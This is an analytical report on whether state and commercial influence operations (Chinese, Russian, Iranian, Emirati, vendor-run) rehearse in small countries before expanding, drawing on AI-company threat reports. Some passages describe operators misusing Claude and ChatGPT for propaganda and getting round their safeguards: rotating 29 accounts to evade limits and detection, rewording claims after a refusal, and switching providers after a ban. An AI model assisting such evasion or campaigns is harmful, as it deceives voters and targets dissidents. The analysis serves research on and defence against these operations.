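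In October 2025 OpenAI reported an operation it called "Nine-emdash Line", a play on the nine-dash line that marks China's claims on maps of the South China Sea. Accounts on X used OpenAI's models to write posts supporting the Dutertes and attacking Marcos and Vietnam, another rival claimant. Philstar had spotted some of the accounts that August. *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign*, from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found the wider effort still running in April 2026, when fifty Spamouflage profiles filled the comment sections of Filipino activists' Facebook pages. The profiles named particular officials in corruption stories, which took some knowledge of local politics and would mean little to readers abroad.

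One X account is a possible link between the Philippine operation and posts aimed at Americans. It belonged to a cluster that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, and it posted both a ChatGPT-made cartoon of Donald Trump and images of Marcos that Nine-emdash Line accounts had shared. OpenAI thought the overlap too thin to establish that the same people ran both operations. At most it shows that one account posted about both subjects, and there is no sign that a result in the Philippines changed what anyone posted to Americans.

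The order of dates does little to support the pilot claim either. Philstar found the Philippine network a few months before the American cluster became visible, but OpenAI had already reported Chinese accounts posing as American veterans in June 2025. Some accounts also moved from American subjects to Philippine ones. DFRLab found that some profiles now attacking Marcos had earlier posted about drug use in the United States, while others had advertised visa-free travel to China. At least two carried the logo of a Telegram shop that sells Facebook profiles, so some of the earlier posts may have come from previous owners.

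### Japan and the "cyber special operations"

Japan, too, was a target before the surge of AI content in Taiwan, as Spamouflage had published in Japanese about the wastewater in August 2023. The campaign against Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, began 21 months after Taiwan's election.

OpenAI's evidence of operators learning comes from a campaign in Japan, and what they learned was about Japan. The first hashtag, which called Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont", was awkward Japanese. In November accounts switched to a more idiomatic version, and one YouTube channel reposted the same video under the new wording, but none of the channel's copies had more than four views by 28 November. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose ChatGPT prompts exposed the campaign, said platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

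The people behind the campaign had previously targeted mainly Chinese dissidents. One X account that attacked Takaichi in November had last been active in January, when it insulted "Teacher Li", a dissident who posts news from China, and a human rights group. The user's reports describe more than 100 tactics against dissidents and other critics. In 2023, operators circulated a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the activist Jie Lijian. They also claimed to have created fake accounts in dissidents' names on the social network Bluesky before the dissidents could establish themselves there. They reported millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones.

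One passage does read like the assessment of a trial. A security official reported that operators had forged US county court documents to persuade a social media platform to remove an account, and wrote that the attempt was incomplete but showed potential. This is close to the internal evidence needed to call an operation a pilot, since someone tried a method, judged it and perhaps meant to use it again. But the trial targeted a critic of the party on an unnamed platform and had nothing to do with Taiwan. Operations against exiled dissidents, wherever they live, are the place to look for early signs of this unit's new methods.

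One unit posted more than 50,000 times on Western platforms, but by the user's own count, fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. Those results would give a manager little reason to use the method elsewhere, although a bureaucracy that rewards volume might do so anyway.

### American debates about AI

The two Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 took up domestic disputes in the United States. OpenAI described the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon", the campaign that played on energy prices, as "testing narratives" against AI infrastructure. This does not support the pilot claim, because both the audience and the subject of the test were American.

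The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", targeted several audiences at once, and its main theme was American power. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes operators who prompted in simplified Chinese, called their own accounts a "water army" and ordered cartoons that showed Trump but never China or Xi Jinping. They asked for material in English, Italian and Japanese, and in traditional Chinese for Taiwan. AI translation lets a team write for Taiwan and Italy at the same time, which removes much of the reason to try one before the other.

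In late 2025, related accounts began falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their personal data. OpenAI compares this with a 2022 campaign in which Spamouflage attacked the mining company Lynas over a planned rare earths plant in Texas, then attacked Canadian and American competitors. Both times, fake accounts targeted private firms in an industry that Beijing had recently made a priority. The five-year plan of 2021 singled out rare earth materials, and in October 2025 the party's leadership recommended the same emphasis on AI for the next plan. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and OpenAI is describing an attack on itself. Still, tracking Beijing's industrial priorities would have pointed to American AI companies as likely targets in late 2025, while watching Taiwan would not have.

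## Russian campaigns from Moldova and Armenia to Africa and Latin America

The two Russian networks with the longest record of dated campaigns, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, targeted France, the United States and Germany before Moldova and Armenia. That order does not fit the idea that Russian operators rehearse on small countries before taking on large ones. Moldova and Armenia would be obvious places to rehearse, because both are former Soviet republics whose governments have turned towards the European Union, and both recently held elections that Moscow tried to sway.

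### The order of targets

Storm-1516 invents scandals about politicians, often with a staged or AI-altered video. It places them on a fake news site or in a real outlet abroad, and accounts on X then spread them. Microsoft considers the network a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian institute, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, for directing and subsidising deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election. VIGINUM, the French agency, thinks the same institute may produce Storm-1516's material.

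Matryoshka, which some researchers call Operation Overload, puts invented claims under the logos of real news organisations and institutions. Its accounts also send the fakes to journalists and fact-checkers with a request to verify them, which wastes their time and can publicise the fakes.

| Period | Country | Storm-1516 | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Ukraine, for Western readers | Earliest known stories | Earliest known fakes |
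| Summer 2024 | France | A fake campaign site offering money for votes | Fakes about the Paris Olympics |
| Autumn 2024 | United States | Invented scandals about Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Fake videos with FBI and media logos |
| Winter 2024–25 | Germany | Fake news sites and invented scandals | Fake videos with media logos |
| From spring 2025 | Armenia | 45 campaigns by June 2026 | – |
| By September 2025 | Moldova | Smears from a linked front group | Smears of President Maia Sandu |
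| Spring 2026 | Hungary | Marketing accounts spreading its stories | A fake Human Rights Watch claim about the Hungarian border |

A dash means only that no clearly dated example is available. Russian operators targeted American politics before the November 2026 midterms with the video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico. Whichever network made the video, Russian operators had already targeted Americans two years earlier.

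The pilot claim predicts the opposite order. Uneven detection could explain some of the difference, since American, French and German investigators were looking for Russian campaigns at home in 2024 while few people were looking in Armenia. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Storm-1516 works largely in English on X, where those same investigators can see its posts. A run of fabricated stories about Armenia in 2023 would probably have left posts for them to find later.

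Election dates explain the order better. France voted in the summer of 2024, the United States that November, Germany in February 2025, Moldova in September 2025 and Hungary in April 2026. Google says covert Russian operations mainly target the West and Russia's neighbours, with intermittent work in Africa and the Middle East, and attributes this narrow scope to finite resources. An operator short of staff would naturally turn to the next important vote.

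The election calendar explains the timing less well in Armenia, where Storm-1516 began operating more than a year before the parliamentary election of 7 June 2026. Storm-1516 had another reason to start then, because Armenia's parliament had passed a law in March 2025 to begin seeking EU membership.

### Forty-five campaigns against Armenia

The fullest study of any of these efforts is DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, a joint investigation with the Armenian outlet CivilNet. It covers 45 campaigns, most of them meant to discredit the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. In the invented stories, Pashinyan was giving away territory, admitting 250,000 refugees and replacing ministers with LGBTQ activists, and his wife was seeing a Muslim man. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, estimated that Storm-1516's recent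 effort against Armenia was larger than its effort against any other country.

The investigators collected more than 1,650 original posts from X, dated June 2025 to June 2026, and studied 15 of the campaigns in detail. The 475 posts in those 15 campaigns drew 149.5 million views but only 175,781 interactions, about one for every 850 views. DFRLab has moderate confidence that operators paid some of the accounts, and VIGINUM had separately reported such payments. One French user was allegedly offered €100 to post a video about Pashinyan, but the offer is unconfirmed.

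To find accounts working from a shared script, the investigators compared the wording of posts within each campaign. Their program gave more weight to words that set a post apart from the others, then scored each pair of posts from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (identical). Posts from six accounts scored above 0.75 in eight to twelve campaigns each. A high score doesn't prove coordination, because people writing about the same event mention the same names and places. Translating about a tenth of the posts into English may also have made them look more alike than they were.

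About 91% of the posts in the detailed sample were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. Of the 224 posts whose authors' country could be identified, 118 came from the United States. DFRLab concluded that the main aim was to shape how outsiders saw Armenia. If so, the operators could not have used most of this activity to test how Armenians respond. They could have learned something about English-speaking X users, but they had been writing for those users since 2023.

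That conclusion rests on X alone, and Armenian-language news sites also carried this material. The investigators sampled 18 such sites that the Finnish firm CheckFirst had attributed to Storm-1516. All 18 gave their image files short random names built from the same unusual set of letters and digits, which none of 43 other Armenian outlets did. They also shared 476 identical images, usually under a different name on each site. On 13 May, 15 of the sites posted the same picture within about 45 minutes, and from that day none of the 18 used the old naming system. Very likely, one team or one publishing tool was behind all of them.

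A separate group of sites linked Armenia with other countries. DFRLab scored pairs of sites on how closely their underlying page structure matched, on a scale where unrelated sites usually score below 50 out of 100. The Armenian site armeniadaily.am scored 88.3 against torontojournal.ca and 81.1 against a French site, infofrancaisedujour.fr. The sites also used the same commercial design template. Anyone can buy that template, but CopyCop, a network run by the former American police officer John Mark Dougan, had already built fake news sites from a single template, and VIGINUM counts Storm-1516 among CopyCop's main beneficiaries. These results show that the sites had common operators, but don't by themselves show that the operators were Storm-1516.

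The Armenian text shows signs of AI. In otherwise fluent articles, the Russian verb for "stated" appeared untranslated, and a few words joined a Russian stem to a correct Armenian ending. The mainstream Armenian outlets in the sample had no such errors. One article also contained stray English and Chinese fragments, which a multilingual language model could easily produce but a human translator from Russian probably wouldn't. DFRLab describes automated translation as suspected in its analysis but confirmed in its conclusion. The more cautious description is better.

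AI seems to have mattered less in getting people to believe the stories. More than half of the narratives appeared first in established Turkish newspapers and websites, and Storm-1516's accounts then cited "Turkish media reports" as if they were independent confirmation. The investigators found no technical links among the Turkish outlets and did not establish that any of them took part knowingly. VIGINUM and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue see this as part of a wider shift from AI-written content farms to planting stories in real foreign media.

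### The overlap with Moldova

The Storm-1516 network was attacking Armenia by the spring of 2025, and some of the Armenian-language sites were publishing by about the middle of that year. Both began before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, so Russia did not first try its methods in that election and then take them to Armenia, which voted more than eight months later.

Some of the Armenian work came after the Moldovan election. In October and November 2025, new operators revived two websites that had belonged to Armenian companies until 2019, presumably because search engines treat older addresses as more reliable. Two more sites were registered in the last week of November, and six others moved to the same server between November and January. Staff may have had more time for Armenia once that election was over, but both campaigns were already under way, and there is no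 sign that the result in Moldova changed the content or method of the Armenian one.

Several campaigns targeted Moldova. In September 2025 Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found Matryoshka and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a body founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, vilifying Sandu. Advertisements on Meta's platforms were linked to the Russian organisation Evrazia and the television network Moldova24. A Moldovan site in the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Kremlin media in many languages, published a stream of articles in Romanian. *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections*, by Recorded Future, also describes earlier social media campaigns and bribery aimed at the 2024 presidential election.

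### Stories, accounts and an organisation

In early 2025 the American aid agency USAID came under attack in Washington, and the story then spread to Moldova. Between mid-February and mid-March, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova's pre-election landscape* (2025), Russian state media, Pravda sites and Telegram channels spread distorted claims about the agency's work there, often in nearly identical words. Someone monitoring only Moldova would have seen the story after Americans did.

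Researchers at Clemson University identified commercial marketing accounts, many with links to Nigeria or elsewhere in Africa, that switched from promotions to spreading Storm-1516's stories before the Hungarian election. At least seven of them also appeared in the Armenian data. The Armenian campaigns ran before, during and after the Hungarian one, so the overlap doesn't show which country the accounts targeted first. The accounts appear to have been hired to distribute the stories, a service available to any campaign that can pay.

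Evrazia is the best example of an organisation taking its methods from one country to another. It presents itself as a charity and cultural body, and the sanctioned Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor sits on its board of trustees. DFRLab's *From Chisinau to Yerevan* (2026), another investigation with CivilNet, traces the same activities in Moldova and Armenia.

| Method | Moldova | Armenia |
|---|---|---|
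| Aid | Fuel, fertiliser and grain for the Gagauzia region, and cash for 30,000 pensioners, before the October 2024 vote | Food for people displaced from Nagorno-Karabakh, from August 2025 |
| Church petition | mostenire.online, before the September 2025 vote | armspyurk.com, from January 2026 |
| Travel for voters in Russia | Free flights and buses | Offers of plane tickets, March to May 2026 |

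The petition sites are the closest match. Both claimed to defend the national church, ran on Russian servers and collected signatories' personal details. The Armenian site gave an address in Yerevan, but its privacy policy named a Russian citizen in St Petersburg as responsible for the data. It gathered 2,930 signatures in its first month and 224,756 in the next, when it had only a few hundred visitors a month. Some signatures came from rallies, but the increase is hard to believe.

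The travel offers were also partly for show. Mika Badalyan, an Evrazia board member, invited Armenians in Russia to ask for help with tickets, and CivilNet reporters posed as interested voters. Over weeks of messages, they received detailed flight information but no tickets. Armenia's anti-corruption bureau nevertheless opened a criminal case in June 2026 over alleged bribes to hundreds of voters.

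Russia appears to have reused methods from Moldova in other countries without having planned Moldova as a test. Moscow had separate reasons to interfere there, since Moldovans were voting in October 2024 on a president and on whether to write EU membership into the constitution. Evrazia had opened its Armenian branch that June, four months before the votes, so it could not yet have known how its methods had worked in Moldova. The pro-EU side won both votes, the referendum by less than one percentage point. Operators might have seen that as a failure or a near-success, and no internal document shows which.

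The Armenian copy of the petition site appeared about four months after Moldova's parliamentary election and four months before Armenia's. Moldovan authorities had already blocked the original, so anyone who knew it could have recognised the copy in time to act. They wouldn't have needed an AI company's records, which might not have helped anyway. The main sign of AI in Evrazia's Armenian work is a set of apparently AI-generated videos on the Facebook account of the man responsible for the petition site's data.

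None of this visibly spread to Western Europe or North America. Badalyan claimed that rallies for the Armenian church took place on the same day in countries including the United States, Britain and France, but the investigators found no photographs, videos or press reports of them.

### From Bangui to La Paz

Wagner's radio operation in the Central African Republic is older than the AI tools it used. Its station, Radio Lengo Songo, dates from 2017. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda machine*, based on leaked internal documents, describes a budget of nearly $100,000 in May 2024, part of which went to the station. Later that month the station published a photograph of a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, with a headline announcing the arrest of an American spy. The accusation spread through the region's media. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing Enemies* (2026) disputes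 it using 1,400 pages of leaked files from Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) now controls.

The Russian organiser in Bangui added Claude to an established influence system, supplying topics and talking points that Claude turned into scripts, posts and graphics. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes this material as engineered to look locally made. To get it onto the national broadcaster, the organiser provided places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime. The operation also forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

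Politology expanded beyond Africa to Latin America. *Russian agents* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) found that it had set up five offices abroad, including one in Bolivia in 2024. That July, seven "Russian specialists" arrived in La Paz to help President Luis Arce. At least 17 of the network's people had worked for Prigozhin, whose troll farm had targeted Americans years before, so these campaigns did not start in Bangui and reach the United States last.

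Politology paid for coverage on both continents. Forbidden Stories found payments to journalists and outlets of up to $600 in Benin and $2,500 in Argentina, and as much as $10,000 for one article about Libya. Monthly spending on articles often exceeded $300,000. The simpler explanation is that the company bought coverage wherever it had business, but the payments would look the same if operators had learned in Benin that bought articles work and then tried them in Argentina.

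Its plans for Africa served goals in Africa itself. Under a draft strategy described in IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), the operator expected the SVR to help place Russian agents in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. It also expected intelligence on French and American military plans in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. It would have had little need for either if it had been using the country to test methods for Europe.

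### Dark Clark

Dark Clark, OpenAI's Category Five case, may belong to the same network. Its operators claimed credit for work that others had tied to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for the presidential dogs. Lautman adds that they repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both. Some of Dark Clark's reports to its superiors took credit for other people's work, so the operators' claims are weak evidence of who employs them.

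In July 2026 All Eyes on Wagner published an investigation into Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African Republic. It found invoices for subscriptions to both, tied to the person coordinating the work there. The investigation does not connect those accounts to Dark Clark. Still, one organisation paying for the same tools on two continents would be a simpler link between them than a method tested on one and exported to the other.

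Only one piece of Dark Clark's work visibly reached Europe. The operators say that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's education authority and wrote to schools in the city, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles associate with wartime massacres. Some schools reportedly complied and sent photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then covered the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to the coverage.

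OpenAI confirmed the press stories, but not everything the operators claimed about the schools. Poland seems to have been part of the plan from the start, because Bandera means far more to Polish readers than to Peruvian ones. On that reading, the operators used Peru to produce evidence for audiences that included Poles. A monitor in Warsaw could have had a few days' or weeks' notice, but only by following Peruvian news about Ukraine, an unlikely place to look for a Polish story.

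Dark Clark's fake Social Research Center published more than 60 articles, many of them original work by its unwitting researchers. Bot Mutiny cites OpenAI's observation that, of the 30 covert operations the company has exposed so far, those that place material in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is some reason to watch small news outlets as well as social media.

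### State media working for several regions at once

The four Claude accounts used for Russian state media work covered several regions at once. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles, and spread fabricated claims about Sandu before the September 2025 election. A contractor rewrote Telegram posts in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service. Material from a third account appeared word for word on Sputnik Africa's X feed. An employee of a state outlet used the fourth to write captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for RT's English-language newsroom.

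These desks each served an outlet with its own audience, editors and constant need for copy. They followed no sequence in which one region could have served as a trial for the next. RT already broadcasts in English around the world, so its operators had no need to start in Moldova before targeting large countries. Anthropic couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, and the one Moldovan Telegram post it matched had about 2,000 views.

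### "Stop News" and the International Burke Institute

"Stop News" also targeted Africa and Europe at the same time. When OpenAI first described it in October 2024, the operation was producing English and French material for West Africa and Britain, and it was still targeting both a year later. Neither its tiny African following nor its probably fictional British partnerships were a success it could have copied in the other region.

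The International Burke Institute skipped small countries. Its operators registered the website in February 2025 and gave it a list of eminent experts and a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to those experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. In *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the site listed at least three current or former council experts, none of whom had heard of it.

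The institute's harshest reports concerned France, Germany, the United States and the EU. One operator also had ChatGPT draw logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked it for Russian-language summaries of their posts. These summaries are a form of measurement, but they cover channels already running in the countries the operators wanted to reach. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, many more than the institute's own accounts.

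The operation's own text contained an early sign of its origin. An article about Germany's former "traffic light" coalition, named for its parties' colours, called it the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Readers could notice this without finding an earlier version in a smaller country.

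## Campaigns for hire, domestic campaigns and simultaneous launches

Like the Russian state-media editors, many AI-assisted operators worked on several regions without any visible trial run. Of the 26 influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described between June 2025 and October 2026, 18 (about 70%) looked like paid work for a client, stayed in the operators' own country, or addressed several regions or many languages. Each of these features explains an operation's targets more simply than a pilot does.

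| Feature | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Probably sold to a client | LKM Company, Malaysian election platform, Bogus Bylines, Stop News, Data Center Bandwagon, Kenyan posts | 6 |
| Wholly domestic | High Five, Bangladeshi fake news videos, Kenyan posts | 3 |
| Several regions or many languages | Sneer Review, VAGue Focus, Storm-2035, Stop News, Nine-emdash Line, "Cyber special operations", Tech and Tariffs, International Burke Institute, LKM Company, Russian state-media editors, Iranian propaganda institutions, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | 12 |

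The rows add up to 21 because LKM Company, Stop News and the Kenyan posts each appear twice.

The count of six campaigns sold to clients is probably too low, because a contractor may run what looks like a government's own campaign. OpenAI thinks the operators of Data Center Bandwagon, the Chinese campaign about American energy prices, were a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The count of 12 simultaneous launches is a maximum, because the reports rarely give a separate start date for each region. The Chinese "cyber special operations", for instance, targeted dissidents for years before turning to Japan's Sanae Takaichi.

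Most of the other eight cases also have an evident local purpose. Helgoland Bite and Uncle Spam directly targeted Germany and the United States, the MEK-linked network addressed Iranians, and Trolling Stone defended a man under arrest in Argentina. The Central African radio operation and Dark Clark served Russian aims in the regions where they worked. It is hardest to rule out a pilot for No Bell, which placed articles on African news sites, and Fish Food, the content farm linked to Rybar.

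### LKM Company's fake newsrooms

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, registered the domains for its roughly 70 fake news sites from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. It ran every site from a single deployment, so investigators could trace them all to one operator. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on and promoted the articles, and most of those were created in June and July 2025.

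The agency's prompts to Claude were just as uniform. Each specified the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site, which helped the site rise in search results. Once this system worked, adding a country took little more than a new domain, a language and a political slant.

Anthropic says the network concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC), and changed its politics depending on who was paying. This is a poor way to test a message, because a test would keep the message fixed and compare responses across countries, whereas LKM changed the message, the audience and apparently the customer together.

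The DRC is the best candidate for a first client country. In the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to the country, and its most shared page was the one for Congolese news. Of the 8,913 articles the sites published, 318 (about 3.6%) were about the DRC. These usually took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government directed the work.

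Even so, the DRC was probably not a trial for the other countries. The network had only ten weeks to learn from Congolese readers before building sites for Americans and Brazilians. It also sent Congolese stories abroad. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, adjusting the tone for each region. If a Congolese interest was paying for the campaign, it may have been paying for the foreign sites too.

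### An election platform for Malaysia

The Istanbul firm BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri presented its platform as a defence against disinformation, but its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The firm's operators used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and ran about a thousand fake X accounts.

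Some parts of the platform would work almost anywhere, while others would be useless outside Malaysia.

| Reusable in another country | Specific to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| Software that makes new accounts look real before use, and renews their cookies and internet addresses | Census data and millions of voter records |
| Dashboards that set and count artificial views | Targeting by race, religion and attitudes to royalty |
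| A system that rewrites news reports several times and adds invented bylines | The fake outlet "Malaysia Pulse", whose domain dates from 10 May 2026 |
| | False dossiers on an opposition politician and civil society groups |

It is unclear who paid for the Malaysian work. One request was for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, but that does not prove he or his party was the customer. The firm also pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it got one. Some of the activity may therefore have been an attempt to win business.

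Malaysia Pulse carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without crediting them. A fake newspaper needs many articles, and state media provide them free, so their use doesn't necessarily indicate foreign sponsorship.

### How vendors carry methods abroad

A vendor can spread a method from country to country without any government planning a test. It builds software, fake accounts and templates for one buyer and keeps them when the contract ends. It then reuses them in whichever country the next buyer targets, replacing only the local material. To an outsider, this looks like one sponsor trying a campaign in one country and then expanding it.

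The Tel Aviv firm Stoic worked on two unrelated subjects in the same period, neither as practice for the other. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, the firm produced pro-Israel articles and comments about the war in Gaza, and also tried to influence India's election by criticising the governing BJP and praising the opposition Congress party.

A surveillance vendor followed a similar route over a longer period. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a brochure in leaked Colombian military files to describe a product made by S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a platform with closely matching features, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. The brochure shows the firm offering much the same product to buyers on different continents, though it does not establish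 that Colombia bought anything. Anthropic wrote that it caught the later work in its "pilot stage", meaning an early stage of the product, not a trial in a test country.

Methods can also spread through teaching. One operator in Anthropic's influence cases was preparing a course on the workflow, and students could apply it in countries where the operator had never worked. Banning a vendor from one AI product may not stop it, since the actor behind OpenAI's "A2Z" case later used Claude.

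### Whether a vendor's first client country is a pilot in effect

One could object that a country can serve as a pilot without anyone planning it. If a vendor uses a method in Malaysia, keeps what works and sells the improved version in Brazil, Malaysia has served as the pilot. The same people redeploy the same tools, and the time between contracts may be long enough for Brazilians to prepare.

The objection is right about the tools. Investigators who studied the Malaysian platform could learn how its accounts imitate real users, how its fake outlet rewrites stories and which servers it uses. Those details would help any country where the vendor worked next, just as details from a deliberate test would.

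The vendor's lessons from its first client are more limited. The BBS dashboards counted likes and views, many of which the firm's own fake accounts had produced. Good figures would show that the software worked and might help the firm sell its next contract. They would not show whether Malaysian voters had changed their minds, which a government planning to use the method elsewhere would most want to know.

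The objection also does little to help predict the next target, because a vendor goes where it finds a customer. Someone in Jakarta who knew everything about the Malaysian platform but nothing about the firm's sales pitches, tenders and clients would have no particular reason to expect the platform in Indonesia before Brazil.

It is also hard to tell which client was first. Anthropic saw the BBS platform in Malaysia, but BBS may have had earlier customers whose work involved no American AI model. Claims about Cambridge Analytica have the same problem, because its parent company had worked in so many countries that almost any of them could be called the test. Until a second BBS deployment comes to light, the Malaysian case is only a possible first step in a playbook transfer.

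### Campaigns that stayed at home

The pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh shows how much one person can produce for a purely local audience. The operator worked from Gaibandha District and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. The operator's program, "fake_news_3.py", produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories in about 100 batches of fixed size.

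The videos were for rural supporters of the Awami League, which lost power after the uprising of July 2024. The operator wanted stories simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories accused rival parties and student leaders of being foreign agents or of wanting Taliban-style rule. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work. Some content suited Indian interests, but Anthropic found no evidence of state involvement.

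The program could easily produce fake news in another language, but the operator had no evident reason to want that. The operator's politics and location are enough to explain the choice of Bangladesh.

Domestic campaigns are probably much more common than the three among the 26 cases suggest. Janjira Sombatpoonsiri of Chulalongkorn University in Thailand leads a project with researchers from Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. Sombatpoonsiri's *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem*, which draws on the project's 2024–2025 study, concludes that ordinary users, influencers and private firms now overshadow state-directed efforts in the region. But only one of the six AI cases that targeted East or Southeast Asia, High Five in the Philippines, was wholly domestic.

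The study's most serious example is from Indonesia. Before the 2024 election, coordinated posts accused Rohingya refugees in Aceh of throwing away donated food and stealing from villagers, and in December 2023 a mob attacked a refugee shelter. Researchers interviewed the "buzzers", as Indonesians call people who do influence work. They included homemakers, single mothers and party volunteers. They were motivated partly by money, but they also said they felt a duty to defend the country.

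The study has limits as evidence about influence operations. It rests largely on interviews and the judgment of country researchers, so it gives no percentage for domestic campaigns. Its definition is also broad enough to include open campaigning. For example, supporters of the Thai politician Pita Limcharoenrat coordinated posts comparing him to a Korean pop star, and many such fans are open about who they are and whom they support. Leaving out such campaigning would reduce the domestic total, though paid buzzers who conceal their role would still count.

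Research on the Philippines shows how a domestic trade can improve its methods without trying them abroad. Lanuza, Sanchez and Berizo (2026), in *Chasing the Wind?*, describe a change at each election:

| Election | Main change in the campaigns |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advertising and public relations firms work with very popular influencers |
| 2019 | Operators turn to influencers with small followings, who are harder to trace |
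| 2022 | Satire and insinuation replace many outright false claims |
| 2025 | Some campaigns start using generative AI |

Operators made the 2019 change in response to public pressure on platforms and officials to act against the most prominent partisan accounts. They were therefore learning from enforcement in their own country, and they could use what they learned in the next Philippine election. Their main clients were Filipino politicians.

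Lanuza and colleagues also spent six months following local races, with case studies in Laoag and Cebu City. They looked at how national stories acquired local versions, and found that in some regions groups of influencers acted like agencies, sharing out jobs and helping to set prices. A story that appears in Cebu before Manila might therefore be early evidence of a national campaign, but it might equally be a national story that a local group has adapted. The place where researchers first notice a story does not show where it started.

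### Iranian institutions at home and abroad

The three Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report planned for domestic and foreign audiences together. They were a propaganda office in Mashhad, the Bina Cultural Observatory, and the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has cultural attachés abroad. All three tied their work to a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. They used Claude to write manuals, design personas and turn government bulletins into posts in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. A broader plan covered 20 languages.

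Anthropic describes nothing that made the expansion from six languages to 20 depend on results in the first six, so its account does not show a trial followed by expansion. Because the attachés already had posts abroad and a standing duty to promote Iran's views, the organisation did not need a successful test before it addressed another country.

It is less certain how much of the foreign plan the institutions carried out. The distribution that Anthropic observed included channels on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, which reached Persian speakers in Iran. The Mashhad office ran a content factory called "Catapult", which used dozens of activists and paid for promotion on more than 100 Iranian channels. The domestic audience mattered to these institutions in itself, so the heavier activity in Iran is not evidence that they were rehearsing for foreign audiences, unless an internal document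 shows that they were.

### Bogus Bylines

The operators of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian campaign of invented journalists, went directly to international publications. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. The articles OpenAI found appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times. The US-Iran war explains the faster pace in 2026 better than any result from an earlier trial does.

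NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the publications, the American site Daily Kos and the British-based Middle East Monitor. The Daily Kos posts appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without prior staff review. Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, which is better evidence that the operators could get past an editor.

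The operation may have involved trial and error, since people who pitch to many editors soon learn which ones accept their work. A government watching for campaigns in a particular small country would have missed such testing. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk notes, although the group's own social media comments attracted little attention.

OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial campaign for hire but could not identify the company. If so, the campaign was about the war because the client was interested in it, and the contractor could use its skill at placing articles for a different client. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which a similar Iranian group would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

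### The campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood

Anthropic linked one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It targeted several places because its subject was international: its instructions to Claude described "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Other files attacked UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

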